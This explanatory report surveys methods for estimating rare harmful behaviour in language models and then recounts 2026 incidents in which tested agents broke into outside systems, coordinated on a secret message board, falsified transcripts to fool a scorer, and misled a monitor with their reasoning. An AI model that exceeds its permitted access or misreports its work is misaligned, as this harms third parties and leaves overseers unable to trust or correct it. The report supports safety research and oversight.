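With 100 test queries, the straight line was hardly better than the log-normal model. At that size, the ten highest scores are a tenth of the test and may not belong to the extreme tail. More queries helped the straight line a great deal and the log-normal model very little.

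Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was 19 or more, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by factors of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. A forecast that is too high may lead a developer to delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards, while one that is too low may lead it to release the model without the safeguards it needs and learn of the danger only after users have received harmful replies. The share of forecasts that are too low is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy, because a method that always forecast 100% would never be too low.

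A forecast that slightly underestimates the worst queries can greatly underestimate how common such queries are. When no test query exceeded the threshold, forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by an average factor of six or seven with the straight line and 2,000 to 11,000 with the log-normal model. Forecasts of aggregate risk, made from tests of 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000, were off by average factors of about 19 and 330 respectively.

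A smaller experiment measured something closer to what a developer wants to know. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When every test query had less than a 50% chance of producing such information but some deployment query had more than 50%, the method predicted the rise 75% of the time.

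They also tested whether instructions from a business using the model, such as to act as a medical assistant, could make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts for individual questions were off by about 15% on average and too low 24% of the time. But a model's multiple-choice answers may be poor predictors of what it does when it can act freely.

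### When the line is wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the straight-line forecast on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

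They identify two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the line stays straight. The forecast will be too low if the riskiest queries become more dangerous faster than the line predicts, and too high if their danger levels off.

The second assumption is that the test contains the most dangerous kinds of query. Suppose 1 query in 20,000 is in an unusual style that makes the model far more likely to misbehave. A test of 999 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 queries in use would include about five. If the test missed them, its ten highest scores would give no information about them, even if those scores fell neatly on a line.

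Even when both assumptions hold, chance affects the ten scores. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of assigning shares to these scores tends to make forecasts slightly too high, which is one possible reason the original forecasts were too low less than half the time.

To make the forecast more accurate, researchers have tried changing the model itself. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could become easier to forecast by becoming uniformly bad, so they block any training step that would raise a query's risk score. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst risks about as much as training for safety directly. It still needs training queries that resemble the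 dangerous ones, and the forecast could be wrong if a kind of query is missing from both the training and the test.

### Importance sampling

Researchers have also tried to make failures more common during testing and then correct their estimates to account for the increase. In an early example, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues learned which starting conditions were dangerous using data from less robust versions of a software agent, which failed more often. Concentrating tests on those conditions let them find failures with 198 times fewer trials in one setting and 3,100 times fewer in another.

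*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of a rare failure. The tester samples from a distribution in which the failure is common, then weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs would make a small language model choose a particular next word. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. With only 65,536 runs of the model, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal calculations, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, and if it finds none, its estimate is zero.

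Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of a single fixed query. They alter a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) so that it refuses less often. They then take replies from this less safe variant and weight each one by how likely the original model would be to write it.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some query once in 10,000 times. The tester takes 500 replies from the variant, and 200 are harmful. If each of those replies is 4,000 times as likely under the variant as under the original, the estimate is

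(200 × 1/4,000) ÷ 500 = 1 in 10,000.

With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have had only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful reply.

The variant must not differ too much from the original. If it writes harmful replies that the original would almost never write, those replies will have weights close to zero and a few unusual replies will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the variant with the original, or let the variant begin a reply and the original finish it. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the best combination automatically.

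The researchers compared importance sampling estimates from 1,000 weighted replies with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones for the 313 harmful requests. The two generally agreed, and the researchers report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies overall. However, the comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far below what the comparison could confirm.

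Small changes in wording had large effects. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated elicitation probability for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern in a subset of 100 requests, with 100 replies to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings of the same request are safe.

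Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst-query risk among the rest, with good results. They split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both parts. That makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of replies needed for a straight-line forecast. A forecast from 1,000 queries needs an elicitation probability for each one, which would take ten million replies at 10,000 per query but only 500,000 at 500 per query. Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, so outside auditors can use it only on models whose developers share them. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

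### Models seen only from outside

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, offer a method for testers who can only send prompts and read replies. They work up to a rare failure in stages:

1. Turn random numbers into 1,000 artificial prompts, each made of 40 words or word fragments from the vocabulary of a small public model.
2. Send them to the model under test and score how severe each reply is.
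3. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe replies. The lowest score among them is a level that one prompt in ten reaches.
4. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts to produce 900 new ones, and reject any change that takes a reply below that level.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target severity, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

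They applied this to two ways a model can waste computing power: writing extremely long replies and repeating itself endlessly. For OLMo-3-7B, one prompt in ten produced a reply of at least 479 tokens (words or word fragments). Of the prompts at that level, one in ten reached 992 tokens, and of those, 38.5% reached the target of 20,000. The estimated share of prompts that reach the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%. This estimate used 2,800 prompts.

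The estimates took between 200 and 3,700 prompts across ten models with public weights and two commercial ones. The chance of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because the models ran at different reasoning settings and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude.

Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five runs of their method fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

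The main weakness is that nobody writes prompts like these. When the researchers built the prompts from a different small model's vocabulary, the estimated chance that Qwen3.8-27B would repeat itself endlessly fell from 5.0% to 0.09%. They call their results "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The method also needs a severity score with many levels, because it works through intermediate stages that a yes-or-no grade doesn't provide.

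Testers with access to a model's internals can work towards a rare behaviour in stages without artificial prompts of this kind. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a search through the model's activations, which, unlike text, can change gradually.

| | Straight-line forecast | Importance sampling | Staged search from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | Highest risk among many queries | Elicitation probability of one query | Share of artificial prompts that produce a severe reply |
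| Sample size | 100–1,000 queries | 500–1,000 replies per query | 200–3,700 prompts |
| Reported accuracy | Within a factor of ten in 72% of forecasts | Close to results from 10,000 ordinary replies | Consistent with direct sampling in four cases |
| Access needed | Elicitation probability of each query | Model weights | Prompts and replies |
| Main assumption | The highest scores continue along a straight line | The less safe variant fails in the same ways as the original | The artificial prompts are a useful basis for comparison |

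### Conditions for all these methods

Someone must define the behaviour before using any of these methods, so a developer still has to search replies for new problems such as calculator hacking.

A grader must also recognise the behaviour, and when the behaviour is rare, a single mistake can greatly distort the estimate. In the importance sampling example, each harmful reply counted as 1/4,000 because the original model was much less likely to write it than the model used for sampling. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply that both models were equally likely to write, that reply would count as 1 and raise the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%. A grader that misses harmful replies makes every estimate too low.

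Finally, test queries must resemble those the model will receive. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same set, so their results show how well the method forecasts behaviour over more queries, but not over different kinds of queries. In deployment, for example, people who want harmful answers change their queries when the model refuses. Elicitation probabilities may also be lower in the test than in deployment if the model can distinguish test queries from real ones.

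A developer can reduce the mismatch between tests and real use by testing on recent conversations, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulation. Under the 3/*n* rule, a sample with no failures only gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but elicitation probabilities from the same conversations could indicate whether the model came close to failing. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability after release. If this probability rises towards a dangerous level, the developer can act before the first harmful reply.

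## AI agents in 2026: overseers who learned late of serious failures

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Whether good average performance is enough for an agent depends on how much harm a few of its actions can do. In 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of outside companies, and in some cases the developer did not learn of it until days or months later.

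### When a good average is enough

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over a long period. The owner of such a system doesn't have to foresee every difficult case and can keep retraining the system on the cases that arrive. When those cases change, the system may do badly until retraining corrects it, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm because each one is small.

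The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to the total value, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before its owner can retrain it on the latest data, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what its owner intends, within a constant multiple of

ρ × *k* × √*T*.

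Suppose each decision can gain or lose at most $1, *k* is 100, *T* is 100 million and the constant is 1. The total loss is at most 1 × 100 × 10,000 = $1 million, or one cent per decision, and this average falls as *T* grows. If a single decision can do $1 million of damage, the limit rises to $1 trillion, so it offers no protection to a system whose ordinary decisions are worth $100 million in total.

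The argument assumes that the system can't do anything irreversible before its next retraining, such as corrupting the training process or seizing control of resources. It also assumes that the owner can tell good decisions from bad ones, because retraining on a faulty measure makes the system better at the wrong thing. Finally, it assumes that retraining works. Mathematicians have proved a limit of this form only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have, though Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect something similar in practice.

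Even then, small stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny steps if people can't understand any of them. An insurer that never learns which of its denials were wrong has this problem, even if the stakes of each denial are small. It can't correct a mistake it hasn't found, so in practice *k* includes the detection delay.

### Failures that do not behave like random errors

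The 3/*n* rule for tests that find no failures assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Both assumptions may be wrong for AI agents, because one agent's failure may cause another's, and failures may depend on conditions that the tests leave out.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model has solved 198 of the 898 exercises, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on a secret message board, where they planned the attack. An unsolved exercise was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A test made only of solvable exercises would have given OpenAI much less warning.

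A failure can be rare overall but common under certain conditions. Anthropic assessed four break-ins by its own models and recreated one in which Claude Mythos 5 had faced a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Suppose only one task in 10,000 has such conditions. A developer who tests the model on 1,000 random tasks then has about a 92% chance of seeing no failure, while a single test under those conditions would produce one about 80% of the time.

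Failures can also spread between agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the Hugging Face attack for METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. One of them started the main message board, about 1,200 joined it, and about 700 took part in the attack. The attackers were at most about 3.5% of the agents, but they acted together. An average over separate agents doesn't measure what agents can do together, and those on the board reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

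Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as the earlier evidence on evaluation awareness suggests. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model made the opposite mistake and kept writing that it was in a simulation while it acted on the real internet. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, always after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to tell what they would do in a real environment.

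Some evidence also makes these failures easier to explain. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that a model had goals beyond its task, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what it had done. It had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier tests, including reckless actions and reasoning biased towards whatever let the model continue. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic's newer models do better on tests designed after the incidents.

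The OpenAI case fits that pattern less easily. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, trying to mislead the automated scorer. OpenAI saw little evidence that they were trying to mislead human reviewers, but an overseer who relies on transcripts needs them to be accurate, whoever the agent meant to deceive. OpenAI also found that agents were less than a hundredth as likely to attack outside infrastructure under the instructions and software it uses for customers. That is reassuring for customers, but it also means that a failure rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

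### Detection delays in three cases

The table compares three cases by when the developer or tester learned that its own agents were responsible.

| What happened | First known failure | Who noticed first | Developer or tester knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
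| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in old transcripts | August | Early September |
| Agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute targeted real people and organisations | 25 July | The institute's security team | 28 July | 4 August |

OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its agents. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among their files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same incident, had already done so.

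The delay is much longer if it starts with the first warning.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders responsible for incidents did not learn how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
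| 5 July | Agents had caused an outage and gained administrator access to an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July |

Fifty-five days passed between 26 May and 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. As with Robodebt, the case raises the question of whose knowledge counts as the owner's. Several people at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem, but apparently nobody with authority over the response had put the parts together.

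The delay allowed further harm. On 19 July, before OpenAI had made the connection, agents in later tests gained wide access to the company's own research systems. In one case, they did so by reusing material that earlier agents had left behind.

These dates come mostly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, but their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July is independent evidence that the victim went public before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

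On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of past cybersecurity tests. All the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 outside systems installed it. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only when it searched the transcripts. In the other two cases, Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, and an unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped once it identified the system as real.

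The first search missed a set of transcripts that included the January break-in. Anthropic noticed them in August, at least six months after it happened, while collecting material for METR to review. Preparing for the outside investigation therefore exposed a failure before the investigators started work.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, and the search found the four known incidents but no others as severe. This evidence is useful but limited, because a search that misses half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like, which made them easier to find.

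Anthropic also took longer to understand the failures than to find them. In July it described them as closer to operational errors, because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

### The 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had the shortest delay of the three. Its *Incident Report* concerns a comparison of two simulated computer networks, in which agents based on seven models tried to solve hacking challenges. To measure what the models could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

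| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because someone was vigilant.

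The usual result of such a test is a success rate, the share of runs in which the agent solved the challenge, regardless of what it did on the way. An agent that attacked a stranger would count as a success if it solved the challenge, and otherwise would be counted the same as one that gave up. The ten runs together could change the success rate by at most 8.2 percentage points, and if they had all counted as successes, the models would have seemed more capable.

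A safety score would also have been misleading if AISI had averaged it over all the models. About 92% of all runs contained no unsanctioned action, compared with 79% of Mythos 5's runs. The case with the invented people made up less than 1% of the runs. Even the count of 19 gives that attack the same weight as a minor step in the same run.

The percentages are not estimates of how often these models misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Mythos 5*, AISI presents the 19 actions as a count, not a rate. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that there was no permitted solution. That may have encouraged it to try something that wasn't permitted, but agents also overstepped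 in some runs where they had what they needed. The result for the other five models is also weak evidence, because even if their 44 runs had been independent, the 3/*n* rule would allow a failure rate of up to about 7%.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

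The public learned of these runs on 4 August. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), another testing organisation reported similar cases the same day. The cluster of disclosures that summer doesn't necessarily mean that such failures had become more common, since OpenAI's announcement had given other organisations a reason to look for them.

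### What the published risk assessments covered

Anthropic had been publishing assessments of the risk from its models for some time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. It concluded that the risk of a model acting on its own in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had shared on 3 March. An early version of that model had broken into outside systems in January, but nobody at either organisation knew about it until August.

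The break-ins were serious, but none was a catastrophe, so they are compatible with these assessments' forecast of very low catastrophic risk. However, the assessments relied partly on knowledge of how the models had behaved, and that knowledge didn't include the January incident.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises a later, 186-page Anthropic report from August 2026, which considers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Zvi's critical commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, also points to a case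 in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Part of the reason is that it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on tasks that reward a model for respecting limits and one without those tasks. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

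A more specific test might have helped, but its average could also have been misleading. After the incidents, Anthropic built 12 scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and scored the models from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, worse than the newest models (about 1.7) but better than seven older ones (about 4.5 to 5.9). Its scores varied widely between runs, but an owner who looked only at the averages would have seen an improvement on most earlier models.

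At OpenAI, the model that drove the attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour from simulated ChatGPT conversations, described earlier, were about models it planned to release, so they could not have covered this one. OpenAI now plans to test alignment throughout a model's life, even if only its staff use the model. The two companies therefore learned late for different reasons, and no single metric explains both delays.

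### Wider monitoring

OpenAI is extending its monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools. It uses other models to check the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security. OpenAI wants staff to be notified within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, it expects them to pause the activity.

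OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but an alert might not have been enough. The people who received the 27 June alert investigated it, correctly traced it to the test and let the test continue. The expectation that staff will pause when in doubt may matter more than the extra monitoring, but only future incidents can show whether staff will follow it.

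Anthropic tested two existing safeguards on the transcripts of its first three incidents. One, auto mode in its programming tool Claude Code, checks each action before the agent takes it. The other, an offline monitor, is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident |
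| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote that it had done harm |

The offline monitor missed the worst incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of them. For the research model, the reasoning revealed the incident. Overseers should therefore probably run monitors both with and without the reasoning, since it can mislead a monitor but can also contain evidence the monitor would otherwise miss.

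Anthropic has also built monitors that stop a run when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It reports that they reliably catch all these behaviours, but it developed them after discovering the first incidents, so a new kind of failure would be a harder test.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and IANS's experts think OpenAI's report leaves open what standards the industry should adopt. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

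### Outside evaluators

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Since August, outside reviewers have worked under very different terms.

| Review | Access | Developer's control over publication |
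|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the reviewers describe every important redaction |
| High-stakes misalignment at Anthropic, October | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, November | About 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

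Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They expect the terms of future reviews to differ because Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. Reviewers who see only a company's report can check its reasoning, but they have little chance of finding an incident the company missed.

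The November review went much deeper. The reviewers say in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely publish their main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. The reviewers could find this out because they had seen the private data, but outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust.

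Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious reason for some secrecy, but a company could give it for almost any redaction, and readers can't judge whether it applies to text they haven't seen. McCandlish said the review was separate from Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators in the company, and that it showed why such evaluators are a good idea.

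Reviewers also depend on the companies' goodwill. METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it accepts free use of the models, worth roughly $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They say this concern influenced some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the report, but they stand by its conclusions.

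Anthropic has since agreed to a METR investigation of its four break-ins, initially for eight weeks. METR will be able to read transcripts from outside the incident periods, and staff may tell it confidential information. That access could help METR look for failures that Anthropic hasn't found, which the OpenAI investigation was too narrow to do.

### Pausing

By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it had to shut down a remaining low-traffic version from the same family, which shows that a pause also depends on the owner knowing what is running.

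One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and perhaps the last one people will get. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

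METR's November assessment gives some support to critics of a voluntary slowdown. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Most of that period came before Amodei's appeal, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards.
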